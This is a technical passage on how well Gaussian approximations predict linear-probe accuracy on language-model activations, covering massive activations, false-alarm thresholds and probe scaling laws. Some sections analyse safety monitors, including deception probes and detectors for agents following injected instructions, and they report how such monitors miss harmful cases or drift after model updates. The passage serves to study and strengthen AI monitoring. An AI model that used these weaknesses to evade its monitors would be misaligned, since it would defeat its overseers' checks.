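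- **Neither.** If one outlier coordinate dominates the length, normalising can create the problem. Suppose 4,095 coordinates have variance 1 and one has variance 10,000. When the outlier is two standard deviations from zero, the activation is 3.3 times as long as when the outlier is near zero. Dividing by the length then shrinks all the other coordinates together by that factor. Removing or rescaling the outlier first avoids this.

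Averaging over tokens can also produce a random scale, because responses vary in length. If token activations were independent around a class mean, the noise in an average over ten tokens would be ten times as large as in an average over 1,000. Tokens in one response are not independent, so the real effect is probably smaller, but normalising each token before averaging would not remove it.

A Fisher probe also needs the covariance, and a few long activations can dominate the covariance estimate. El Karoui (2009) shows that random lengths change the distribution of the sample covariance's eigenvalues, so corrections that assume the standard Gaussian law for these eigenvalues are inaccurate. *Heavy-Tailed Principal Component Analysis* (Sayde, Khater and colleagues, 2026) proves that a logarithmic loss recovers the principal directions of g from the distribution of h, even when h has infinite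 variance. The paper's estimators outperformed the ordinary covariance on heavy-tailed data.

### Thresholds for rare false alarms

An error of 0.02 in predicted accuracy seldom matters, but the same tails do far more harm in the part of the distribution that monitors depend on. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) calls high recall at a low false-positive rate paramount, because blocking too many conversations makes a service unusable. Speed is less of an obstacle, because the probe in that work reduced output throughput by only 0.6 per cent when it ran on an additional GPU.

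Suppose a monitor's scores have mean 0 on harmless requests and mean 4 on harmful ones, with standard deviation 1 in both classes. An engineer assumes the scores are Gaussian and uses the normal distribution to set the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate. The table shows what happens if the scores in both classes instead follow the rescaled Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that trigger an alarm.

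| Intended false-alarm rate | Gaussian threshold | Actual false-alarm rate | Threshold needed | Detection rate, Gaussian prediction | Detection rate at the needed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.5% | 2.61 | 95% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.52% | 4.57 | 82% | 25% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.24% | 7.50 | 61% | 0.3% |

At the rates in the last row, a service with a million harmless requests a day would get about 2,400 false alarms a day instead of 100. Raising the threshold to 7.50 corrects the false alarm rate but makes the monitor almost useless. When the intended false alarm rate is 5 per cent, the actual rate is 4.4 per cent, so a test at that rate would not reveal the problem.

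The AUROC hardly changes. The Gaussian formula predicts 0.998, and the true value is 0.994. The highest-scoring 0.1 per cent of harmless requests appear in only 0.1 per cent of the pairs that AUROC compares, so changing their scores moves the AUROC by at most 0.001, even though these requests determine the threshold.

If the tails come from random variation in activation length, the engineer can recover most of the lost detection by subtracting the mean harmless activation from each new activation and dividing the result by its length. Harmless scores are then nearly Gaussian, and the threshold of 3.72 gives the intended false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. In the example, the monitor now detects 73 per cent of harmful requests instead of 0.3 per cent. The gain is large because long activations cause most of the false alarms, and dividing by length in effect raises the threshold for those activations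 alone. Dividing by length would not help if the tails came from one non-Gaussian direction.

### Setting the threshold from data

A threshold can also come directly from the scores of harmless examples, without any assumption about their distribution, but low false-alarm rates require many examples. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses a standard bound. The chance that m independent harmless scores all fall below the true threshold for a false-alarm rate α is (1 − α)^m. Keeping this chance to at most 5 per cent requires m to be at least log(0.05)/log(1 − α), or roughly 3/α. That is 59 examples for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent, 2,995 for 0.1 per cent and 29,956 for 0.01 per cent.

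With only these minimum numbers of examples, the engineer has to use the highest observed score as the threshold, which is often higher than necessary. Estimating a false-alarm rate to within about 10 per cent of its value takes around 100 false alarms, which means 10,000 harmless examples for a rate of 1 per cent and a million for 0.01 per cent. A few hundred examples are enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation for a Gaussian fit well, but the fit gets the low rates by extrapolating beyond the data.

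The examples must also match the unit over which false alarms are counted, such as a token or a whole task. Gao points out that a monitor with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per check raises at least one false alarm in 40 per cent of harmless tasks if each task involves ten independent checks. To keep the rate per task low, a monitor that checks every token needs a far lower rate per check, and so a threshold further into the tail, although dependence between neighbouring tokens reduces this effect.

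### What probe monitors achieve at low false-alarm rates

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have turned probes from diagnostic tools into safety monitors, which need little extra compute because they reuse activations the model has already computed. Published results at a fixed false-alarm rate are more mixed than one would expect from the AUROCs.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) summarises work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on a probe that detects deception. The probe had an AUROC above 0.998, and at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate it missed 4 per cent of the deceptive responses in one dataset. With Gaussian scores and an AUROC of 0.998, a probe would also miss about 4 per cent. This fits the table above, where the Gaussian prediction of the detection rate at 1 per cent false alarms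 is nearly right even with heavy tails.

Gao's own results are worse. Gao tested two monitors that combined activations with visible text features, with thresholds set for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 and detected 64 per cent of positive cases, while the equal-variance Gaussian formula predicts 78 per cent. The monitor for predicting refusals had an AUROC of 0.935 and detected 72 per cent, slightly above the predicted 69 per cent. Gao's thresholds include a safety margin, which lowers detection however the scores are distributed.

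The Gaussian prediction is much further off in the third case. An activation monitor predicted whether an AI agent that had read a malicious instruction would carry it out. Its AUROC was 0.922, but with false alarms limited to 5 per cent it detected none of 38 positive cases. That limit covered ten attempts per case, so it allowed about 0.5 per cent per attempt if the attempts are independent. Gaussian scores with the same AUROC would exceed such a threshold in 29 per cent of unsafe attempts. The safety margin may explain part of the shortfall, and 38 cases is a small sample, but an AUROC above 0.9 did not guarantee a usable alarm.

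In the same experiment, thresholds meant for a 10 per cent false-alarm rate gave rates of 18.7 and 20.0 per cent on the test data. Gao set the thresholds from ranked scores without assuming a Gaussian, so the likely cause is a difference between the calibration and test data, not the shape of the tail.

Shire and Kim isolate a similar problem by updating the language model while keeping the prompts, probe and threshold fixed. In the worst of 18 cases, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any case. If the scores on harmless prompts were Gaussian with a constant spread, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would explain the rise. If the scores on harmful prompts shifted by the same amount, the AUROC would not change.

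A model that used only the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores after the update predicted the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90 per cent of 63 further cases. It did so in 77 per cent of the 22 cases where the rate had moved. The mean and standard deviation can therefore be enough to predict how a false-alarm rate near 1 per cent will change, though the experiment doesn't test rates of 0.1 per cent or lower, where the Student-t example goes most wrong. Shire and Kim corrected the change by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts, which needed no new labels and brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

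## Measuring real activations against the assumptions

Whether any of these failures affects a particular probe depends on its input activations. Researchers have measured many residual streams, often for other purposes such as compressing models, and found large departures from a Gaussian. Some of the most striking departures do not make the formulas less accurate.

### Outlier coordinates and massive activations

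In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) used the residual stream at a target word's position to probe 25 models for word identity and grammatical features. The largest absolute activation values were near 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but stayed around 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

A value of 8,000 is a massive activation, an extreme value that appears at a few fixed coordinates and a few token positions and hardly changes between inputs. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) puts the usual size at 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical magnitude. The broader term "outlier coordinate" covers any coordinate whose mean or variance is far larger than the others'. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found both in GPT2-Medium, where the same few coordinates were unusually large at every position and the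 most extreme values were at the first token.

Token position probably explains much of the gap between Qwen and Llama. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports massive activations in Llama 3 8B. Llama puts a special start token before every text, so its massive activations mostly fall on that token, which Li and Subramani did not probe. Qwen2.5 normally adds no start token, so the first word of a sentence gets the massive activation instead.

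### How massive activations arise

Massive activations exist only in the middle of the network. Sun and colleagues count each attention or feed-forward sublayer as one block. In Llama 2 7B, block 4 of 64 adds the extreme values, and block 62 cancels them by adding similar values of the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, block 14 of 72 adds them, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them. The blocks in between typically change these coordinates by a hundredth to a thousandth as much, so probes on middle layers read a residual stream that contains massive activations at some positions. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

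Sun and colleagues trace the extreme values to the feed-forward blocks. For the few tokens affected, the block's output on coordinate k is approximately

aₖ(s·x)²,

where x is the normalised activation, s is a fixed direction of length 1 and aₖ is a constant. This constant is very large for a few coordinates, and those coordinates share nearly the same s. When x points along s, they all become extreme together, in almost fixed ratios. Several outlier coordinates can therefore amount to a single direction of variance.

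The details of how massive activations arise are still unsettled. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that one gating coordinate triggers the extreme output once its value is large enough, or, in some models, small enough. It also argues that an earlier 2026 explanation holds for only a few models.

The affected coordinates also differ between training runs. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three copies of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds and found that the copies had none of their three largest coordinates in common. Within one run, the three largest settled after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps and were the same for ten unrelated texts. Outlier coordinates therefore have to be measured separately for each trained model.

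### Can training avoid them?

Trained models rely on their massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) cites earlier work in which setting the largest few to zero made a model collapse. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, fixing the three largest coordinates at zero or at their median raised the loss in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. Researchers disagree about whether a model needs massive activations in the first place, and these experiments do not settle the question.

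Some researchers regard outlier activations as an artifact of architecture and training. Kaul and colleagues attribute them to optimisers such as Adam, which scale each weight's update separately and so give the coordinate axes a special role. They measured kurtosis, a statistic for heavy tails that is 3 for a Gaussian. It was 140 in a GPT-2 model trained with Adam and about 3 in one trained with plain gradient descent, though the second model learned more slowly. By changing the optimiser and the softmax function in attention, they reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without hurting performance. McClendon and colleagues cite a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained by others on a trillion tokens, that did not develop the usual outliers. Sun and colleagues removed massive activations by changing the normalisation, also without making the language model worse.

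Other researchers think the outliers have a function. They often occur together with attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever they contain. Some argue that sinks stop information from different tokens from mixing too much. Vemula tested the artifact view by splitting the residual stream into a scratch channel and a protected channel from which the model produces its output. If outliers arise only because one stream has to serve for both scratch work and output, the protected channel should stay free of them. But the model rebuilt an outlier there, averaging 7 times the size of the median coordinate, compared with 28 times in the ordinary model. A stronger penalty on writing to the channel made the outlier more persistent.

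Vemula's result is weaker than the title suggests. The models had at most 290 million parameters, and the outlier in the larger ordinary model was not concentrated on the start token, so the protected channel did not simply rebuild the same feature. A standard normalisation of attention queries and keys shrank the outlier about as much, to 6.8 times the median. The view that outliers are an artifact has stronger evidence, because some models work without them. But standard training still produces outliers, and most probes read models trained that way.

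The size of the outliers also depends on weight decay, a training setting that shrinks all weights a little at each step. McClendon and colleagues found that the peak magnitude falls roughly as one over the square root of the weight decay.

### How unequal the variances are

Researchers call activations anisotropic when their variance differs between directions, or when a large shared mean makes them all point roughly the same way. Li and Subramani measured the first kind by counting how many principal components it takes to account for a given share of the variance.

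| Model (coordinates) | Half the variance, middle layer | 90% of the variance, middle layer | 90% of the variance, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (4,096) | 240 | 2,051 | 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B (4,096) | 310 | 2,279 | 1,550 |
| Gemma-2-2B (2,304) | 8 | 794 | 611 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (1,536) | 1 | 1 | 452 |
| Pythia-6.9B (4,096) | 1 | 1 | 1,925 |
| GPT-2-XL (1,600) | 1 | 1 | 914 |

If all the components of a 4,096-coordinate activation had equal variance, it would take 2,048 of them to account for half the total variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, 240 components are enough, so the variances are very unequal, even though no single component dominates.

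In the last three models, one component holds at least 90 per cent of the middle layer's variance. A constant coordinate adds no variance, so the extreme coordinate must differ between words in the dataset. This is again probably because of position, with the coordinate at about 8,000 for first words in Qwen2.5-1.5B and near zero for the others. If a tenth of the words came first, that coordinate would have a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 8,000², or about 5.8 million. The other 1,535 coordinates would add only about 150,000 in total if each had a variance of 100.

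The participation ratio, PR = tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²), measures how evenly variance is spread across directions. It equals d when all variances are equal and 1 when one direction has all the variance. The estimation noise of a difference-of-means probe, tr(Σ²)/n, equals tr(Σ)²/(n·PR), so for a given total variance and n, a participation ratio ten times smaller means ten times as much noise. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) reports participation ratios for small 12-layer models with 768 coordinates of around ten in the middle layers and above 70 at the last layer.

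### What kurtosis and histograms can tell

Published kurtosis figures are easy to misread because they often don't describe a probe's scores. Kaul and colleagues, for example, calculate kurtosis across the coordinates of a single activation, which can be high even when every probe score is Gaussian across examples. Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates that are independent and Gaussian across examples, each with variance 1. One has mean 100 and the rest have mean zero. The activation's kurtosis across coordinates is about 2,060, higher than the 1,657 they report.

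*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) instead measures each coordinate's kurtosis across tokens, which is more relevant to a probe, and finds that it is higher in early layers than in deep ones. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures kurtosis within blocks of 16 × 16 values. Average kurtosis was generally lower in models with linear attention or state-space layers than in Qwen2.5, a standard transformer, but all the architectures had some blocks with heavy tails.

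Histograms of individual values look more Gaussian than the outliers would suggest. In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) plotted activations from blocks 8, 16 and 24 of Llama-3-8B. The inputs to the attention and feed-forward sublayers looked roughly Gaussian. The intermediate values inside the sublayers looked more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak, heavier tails and a kurtosis of 6. A Gaussian model therefore fits the data less well for a probe on these intermediate values than for one on a sublayer's input.

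A histogram that pools many coordinates cannot show whether each one is Gaussian. If every coordinate were Gaussian but their variances followed an exponential distribution, the pooled histogram would be exactly Laplace. The surrogate already includes unequal variances, so a Laplace shape that arose this way would be consistent with it.

*Expected Attention* (Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou, 2025) found roughly Gaussian hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. Attention queries, which were clearly Gaussian-like, provide evidence closer to a probe's scores, because in Llama both are weighted sums of activation coordinates. The paper also used only the mean and covariance to predict how strongly future tokens would attend to earlier ones in Llama-3.1-8B. The predictions correlated strongly with the real attention scores, although they could still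 be wrong in size.

*RDQ* (2026) reports that 27 of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B fail a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a distribution with a bell curve, but it lists six layers that pass, which would leave 26. The distribution in layer 23 has two peaks. Despite the apparent contradiction, this finding and the earlier results can both be right, because a distribution can look Gaussian in a plot and still fail the test. Neither determines a probe's accuracy, which depends on the distribution along the direction that the probe reads.

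### Which anomalies break the formulas

A constant large value affects only the mean, and centring (subtracting the average activation) removes it. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 8,000 in both classes and a variance of 1, and the rest of the data follow the two-class example with |m| = 2 and n = 512. Estimation error alone gives this coordinate a weight of about 1/√512, or 0.044, in the difference-of-means probe. Without centring, this adds about 350 to every score, when the scores would otherwise average 4 in one class and −4 in the other. A threshold at zero then puts nearly every example in the same class. Centring restores the accuracy to 0.88. The AUROC is the same with or without centring.

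A nearly constant coordinate can still have a large variance. If its mean is 8,000 and its standard deviation is 1 per cent of that, or 80, its variance is 6,400. Outlier coordinates are therefore worth checking again after centring.

The Gaussian surrogate has the same covariance as the activations, so it already includes their unequal variance across directions. The formulas for a general Σ allow for this, and activations can be strongly anisotropic and still exactly Gaussian. However, a single eigenvalue far above the rest violates the bounded-covariance condition of most theorems in the earlier table.

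Variation in activation length does break Gaussian equivalence, as the random-length model showed. Clusters along the direction that carries the label can also break it, and outlier coordinates can contain such clusters. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) examined large coordinates in Gemma-2-2B on school-level exam questions. Coordinate 1046 responded to numbers and mathematical symbols, and coordinate 2106 to biological terms such as "ATP". Coordinate 334 was large on topic words in both subjects. A probe for subject matter would probably use some of these coordinates, so their distribution within each class would affect its accuracy.

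Roh and colleagues also found that setting the most important coordinate to zero in Qwen-3-8B reduced average exam accuracy by 51 percentage points. This is weaker evidence that the coordinate encodes knowledge, because removing a large constant that later layers depend on could reduce accuracy just as much.

### One coordinate with variance 400

In the two-class example with |m| = 2, d = 4,096 and n = 512, raising the variance of one coordinate that carries no label information to 100 reduced the accuracy of a difference-of-means probe from 0.88 to 0.76. Raising it to 400 made the probe nearly useless, even though the data were still Gaussian.

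1. The probe's weight on this coordinate should be zero, but its estimation error has a standard deviation of 20/√512, or 0.88.
2. If the error is one standard deviation, the coordinate adds 0.88² × 400, or 312.5, to the variance of the score.
3. The other coordinates contribute 12, of which 4 comes from noise along m and 8 from their own estimation errors.
4. The accuracy is Φ(4/√324.5) = 0.59, compared with 0.88 before.

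The accuracy averages about 0.66 over training sets because the weight is sometimes close to zero. The general formula for difference-of-means accuracy gives the typical value, 0.59. The Gaussian model therefore correctly predicts the drop in accuracy, which is a failure of the probe.

The coordinate reduces the participation ratio from 4,096 to 123, even though it has only 9 per cent of the total variance. The ratio uses squared eigenvalues, so the largest one counts for much more. A plot of each component's share of the variance would not look alarming.

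A probe that uses the covariance avoids the problem. The Fisher probe divides the weight on this coordinate by 400, which makes the error from the coordinate negligible. 512 examples are too few to estimate the Fisher probe, but ridge regression with a moderate penalty has much the same effect. The table applies the earlier ridge formula, again assuming a typical error on the large coordinate.

| Probe | Accuracy, all variances 1 | Accuracy, one variance 400 |
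|---|---|---|
| Least squares, no penalty | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Ridge, λ = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ridge, λ = 100 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Ridge, λ = 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Difference of means | 0.88 | 0.59 |

Ridge regression scales the weight on a direction of variance s in proportion to 1/(s + κ), where κ is the effective penalty. With λ = 10, κ is about 18, so the large coordinate's weight relative to the others is about 1/22 of what it is in the difference of means. With λ = 1,000, κ is about 1,000, and ridge regression scales all the coordinates nearly equally.

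An even simpler fix is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which 512 examples determine to within about 3 per cent. This brings the accuracy of the difference of means back to 0.88. It works when the large variance belongs to individual coordinates, as it does for the outliers that Kaul and colleagues attribute to Adam. If the variance lies along a mixture of many coordinates, a researcher can instead remove the leading principal component, but this discards signal if that component carries information about the label.

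The distribution of the large coordinate can also affect accuracy. If the coordinate takes only the values 20 and −20, its variance is still 400, but it shifts each score up or down by about 18. This is far more than the class difference, and accuracy is 0.50 instead of 0.59. Mai and Liao's result about label-free factors does not help here, because a variance this large makes their assumption of bounded eigenvalues unrealistic. The position effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B would produce a two-valued coordinate like this. Ridge regression with λ = 1 still works, because it nearly removes the coordinate from the score.

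### A procedure for checking

A researcher can test whether to trust a Gaussian prediction in six steps. The order matters because problems with token position or centring can distort every later check.

1. Choose the token position and keep it the same for all examples. Leave out the first token, and check whether punctuation or other delimiters also have extreme values, since these are the other common positions. An average over tokens needs particular care. If the first token has a value of 8,000 and the others are near zero, the average is 800 for a ten-token text and 80 for a hundred-token text. The coordinate then measures text length, which may differ between the classes.

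2. Centre the activations using the training mean. Then list the coordinates with the largest remaining standard deviations, and rescale them if they are far above the rest.

3. Inspect the spectrum. Unlabelled activations are enough for this, and they cost only a run of the model on more text. Calculate the participation ratio and the largest eigenvalue's share of tr(Σ²), which is 98 per cent in the example above. The raw sample estimate of tr(Σ²) is too high when examples are few. With 512 examples and 4,096 coordinates of variance 1, it comes to about 36,900 instead of 4,096. Subtracting the squared sample trace divided by n removes most of this bias.

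4. Test whether lengths concentrate, by comparing the centred activations with the Gaussian baseline given earlier. In terms of the participation ratio, that baseline is a standard deviation of about 1/√(2 × participation ratio) of the mean length.

5. Fit the probe and plot its scores on held-out examples, separately for each class. Small samples can miss important departures. If a two-valued attribute accounts for half the score's variance, the kurtosis is 2.5 instead of 3. With 250 examples per class, the standard error of the kurtosis is about 0.3, so the difference could easily be chance. With 1,000 per class it would be more than three standard errors.

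6. Generate Gaussian data with the same class means and covariances, refit the same probe on the same number of examples, and compare its test accuracy with the real one. Repeating this with fresh Gaussian samples shows how much of the difference could be chance.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) gives some support for the fourth step. In seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the standard deviation of activation length was 2.3 to 3.6 per cent of its mean. This is about 2.3 to 3.2 times what independent coordinates of equal variance would give. Unequal variances could explain the excess without any random scale. For example, a Gaussian with a participation ratio of about 490 would have a spread of 3.2 per cent, the same as the instruction-tuned Llama 8B. But Guda used the last token of only 40 short, similarly worded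 prompts and did not centre the activations. A large constant component makes total length look stable even when the rest of the activation varies, so the result may not carry over to a varied probing dataset.

### The matched Gaussian comparison

The sixth step is the most direct test because it compares the quantity the researcher wants to predict. The main difficulty is estimating the covariance. With 512 examples, the sample covariance has zero variance in most directions, and a surrogate built from it would be far too easy to classify. A large pool of unlabelled activations from the same source mostly solves this problem. If the classes are equally common and δ is the difference between their means, the average within-class covariance is the overall covariance minus δδᵀ/4. The researcher then needs labels only to estimate δ, though with few labels the error in that estimate also needs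 correcting.

To draw a surrogate example from a pool of N centred activations, the researcher multiplies each activation by an independent standard normal number, adds the results and divides by √N. The result is Gaussian with the pool's covariance. Testing a surrogate-trained probe on real activations helps to locate errors in the Gaussian model. If the probe does as well as one trained on real data, but better or worse than the surrogate predicted, then the model gives the right probe direction but the wrong score distribution.

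Oskin used matched Gaussian data to study how a transformer layer responds to its input. The models were five training runs of a GPT-2-style network with 125 million parameters. Let h be the activation entering a layer and u the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Oskin compared two linear summaries of the layer:

- the least-squares fit E[uhᵀ]Σ⁻¹ (for centred h), which is the best linear prediction of u from h;
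- the average Jacobian, which is the matrix of derivatives of u with respect to h, averaged over inputs.

Stein's lemma implies that these two matrices are equal when h is Gaussian. On synthetic Gaussian activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, their cosine similarity was 0.98, close to the theoretical value of 1. On the real activations it was 0.44. The layer and covariance were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the non-Gaussian shape of the real activations.

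Each row of the least-squares matrix is a linear probe trained on unlimited data to predict one coordinate of the layer's output. Replacing real activations with Gaussian ones changed these probes considerably. The antisymmetric part of the matrix, which describes rotation rather than stretching, turned by about 65 degrees and shrank by less than a fifth. A Gaussian model can therefore give the wrong direction for a least-squares probe even when its mean and covariance exactly match those of the real activations.

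This failure requires a target that depends nonlinearly on the activation, as a layer's output does. A least-squares probe for class labels is safer, because a surrogate built class by class gives it the right direction. Oskin's models are also much smaller than the ones researchers usually probe. Before relying on a single Gaussian for a regression probe with a numerical target, such as a date or location, a researcher should run the comparison with that target.

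## Testing predicted learning curves on language-model activations

A learning curve shows a probe's error as the number of labelled examples grows. The Gaussian formulas can predict the whole curve from the means and covariance of the activations. Researchers have tested such predictions on trained image networks, and they worked well for ridge regression. Researchers have also measured hundreds of learning curves on language models, but they only fitted curves to the measurements or compared general trends.

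### Ridge curves on trained image networks

Loureiro and colleagues trained a three-layer network on Fashion-MNIST to tell clothes worn above the waist from clothes worn below it. They removed the last layer, which left 2,352 features per image, and fitted ridge regressions to subsets of the images. To predict the errors of these regressions, they estimated the feature covariance from all 70,000 images. The predictions also depend on how the labels relate to the features, but for ridge regression this requires only the variance of the labels and the average product of label and features, which can be computed directly from the data. The predicted training and test errors agreed closely with the measured ones at several stages of the network's training. On MNIST digits, the method also worked for raw pixels and random features, and it correctly predicted the location of the double-descent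 peak.

The agreement got worse as the training subset approached the size of the whole dataset. The theory also failed to predict the classification error on Fashion-MNIST, even though it had predicted the squared error well. It failed again for logistic regression on real CIFAR-10 images, where the scores departed from the predicted bell curve mainly in the tails. The logistic prediction was accurate on images produced by a generator and labeled by another network. This fits the earlier argument that the squared error of ridge regression depends only on means and covariances, while accuracy also depends on the shape of the score distribution.

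Schröder, Dmitriev and colleagues proved the ridge formula for a broad class of features in *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features* (2024). The proof requires that the features have mean zero, that their covariance has no very large eigenvalue, and that smooth functions of them have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. They also trained a three-layer network on odd and even MNIST digits and refitted its last layer by ridge regression. The formula's predictions, computed from covariances estimated from the data, agreed well overall with the results. They caution that the framework describes only some trained networks. A residual stream with massive activations would violate the eigenvalue condition.

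*Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2026) comes closer to transformers. It replaces the output of an attention layer with a Gaussian equivalent, using the dimensions of seven publicly available models. The predicted eigenvalues differed from the real ones by 0.24 to 2.82 per cent on average, and the theory also predicted how a linear readout's training loss falls over time. But the attention weights were random, so the result does not cover the features a language model learns.

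### Compressing activations before probing

Unlabelled activations are easy to collect, and a researcher can use them to reduce the number of coordinates before fitting a probe. In *Optimal Representation Size*, Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) calculate when this helps. Their method finds the top m principal components of a set of unlabelled activations, then fits an unpenalised regression on those components using separate labelled examples. They assume that the activations are Gaussian, with variance 1 in every direction except one, which has a larger variance. They also assume that the target is a linear function of the activations plus noise, and that the numbers of coordinates, components, labelled examples and unlabelled examples all grow in proportion.

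The error in the fitted weights has three parts:

- **Missing signal** is the part of the true weight vector that the regression cannot recover, because the compression discarded it or because there are fewer labels than components.
- **Leaked signal** arises when the compression captures only part of the strong direction. The retained and discarded parts are then correlated, so the regression credits the retained part with some of the discarded signal.
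- **Variance** comes from label noise and from discarded signal that acts as noise. It grows without limit as m approaches the number of labels n, which gives the usual double-descent peak.

The prediction error also includes error along the strong direction, where activations vary most, and unavoidable label noise. Leaked signal makes the weights less accurate but can improve predictions. For example, if the target lies along the strong direction, the retained part partly replaces the discarded part.

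With unlimited unlabelled data and m below n, Njaradi and colleagues' result reduces to a simple formula if the strong direction is the same in both datasets:

squared error = (σ² + discarded signal variance)/(1 − m/n).

This is the earlier ridge formula with D₂ equal to m. Ridge regression shrinks weak directions gradually, while compression removes them completely.

Suppose d = 4,096, the noise has variance 0.25, and the signal has variance 1. The strong direction has variance 10 and carries 0.8 of the signal's variance, and the other directions share the remaining 0.2 equally. The table gives the expected squared error, including the noise. The entry for all components at n = 2,048 uses the general formula because m exceeds n.

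| Labels n | 1 component | 1,024 components | All 4,096 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 9,216 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 40,960 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Keeping one component is best below 9,216 labels, and keeping all of them is best above that number. With fewer labels, estimating the other weights adds more error than their signal removes. The threshold is n = d(1 + σ²/0.2), so compression is better over a wider range of n when the labels are noisier.

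Compression also needs enough unlabelled data to find the strong direction. In this example, the top component is unrelated to that direction when there are fewer than about 50 unlabelled activations. The squared cosine between the two is 0.48 with 512 activations and 0.89 with 4,096. Njaradi and colleagues therefore find that compression helps most when unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are scarce. It helps less if that direction is weak or the target points elsewhere. The second condition matters for transformers because the top component of a raw residual stream may be an outlier coordinate with no information about the label.

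Njaradi and colleagues tested these ideas on Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They took the last token's activation from the final hidden layer, kept the top m components, and trained linear probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews in the SST-2 dataset. They used the number of training steps as a proxy for the amount of unlabelled data. With 2,000 labelled examples, later checkpoints did better when the probes used fewer components. With many more labels, accuracy kept rising as m increased. Probes with a well-chosen m always did at least as well as probes that used all the coordinates. Results were similar on nine language tasks with models of 70 and 410 million parameters. Corrupting some of the labels lowered the best m, as the theory predicts.

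This experiment tests only trends. Njaradi and colleagues describe the agreement as qualitative, and they did not put Pythia's measured covariance into their formulas and compare the predicted error with the probes' error. Training steps are also an imperfect substitute for unlabelled examples, since more training changes the activations. With only about 100 labels, the best m was high again. They attribute this to weak alignment between the task and the leading components, which is plausible, but they did not predict the high m from a measured alignment.

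### Fitted scaling laws for safety probes

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) has the largest set of probe learning curves. Wu and Wei built six datasets with up to a million labels each, covering truth, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. Existing public datasets were unsuitable because, on many of them, probes scored nearly perfectly with 32 labels or the labels ran out before the curve levelled off.

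Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe on 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. One is a logistic regression with a ridge penalty on the last token's activation at one layer, which is the kind of probe the Gaussian formulas describe. The other, a streaming probe, scores every token using all layers and takes the maximum of the smoothed scores. Error here means 1 − AUROC. The fitted curve is

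error = E + (0.5 − E)/(1 + (n/n₀)^g),

where E is the floor reached with many labels, n₀ is the number of labels that covers half the distance from chance to the floor, and g sets the steepness. For a model with P billion parameters, E is proportional to P^(−α) and n₀ to 1/√P.

For truth judgements on the Qwen2.5 family, the streaming probe's error at a million labels fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest. With α = 0.22, each doubling of model size lowered the floor by about 14 per cent. n₀ fell from 8,200 to 240 labels. A steepness of g = 1 was adequate for the streaming probe, but the last-token probe needed g = 0.61.

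Across the 30 combinations of task and family, α ranged from 0.04 to 0.63 for the streaming probe and from 0.05 to 1.1 for the last-token probe. Some of this spread is probably noise, because two families had only two or three sizes. When Wu and Wei fitted pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models in the same way, α for the streaming probe ranged from −0.08 to 0.57.

Laws fitted to at least three smaller models predicted the error of the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72 per cent of cases and within 0.05 in 97 per cent. This is useful for planning, though a difference of 0.02 is large when the error is 0.056. The predictions use no information about the activations except past probe results. Gaussian theory has no formula for α, because it takes the means and covariance as given and does not explain how they change with model size.

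### How these curves compare with the Gaussian formula

For a difference-of-means probe and noise of equal variance in every direction, the Gaussian prediction is

1 − AUROC = Φ(−√2|m|/√(1 + d/(n|m|²))).

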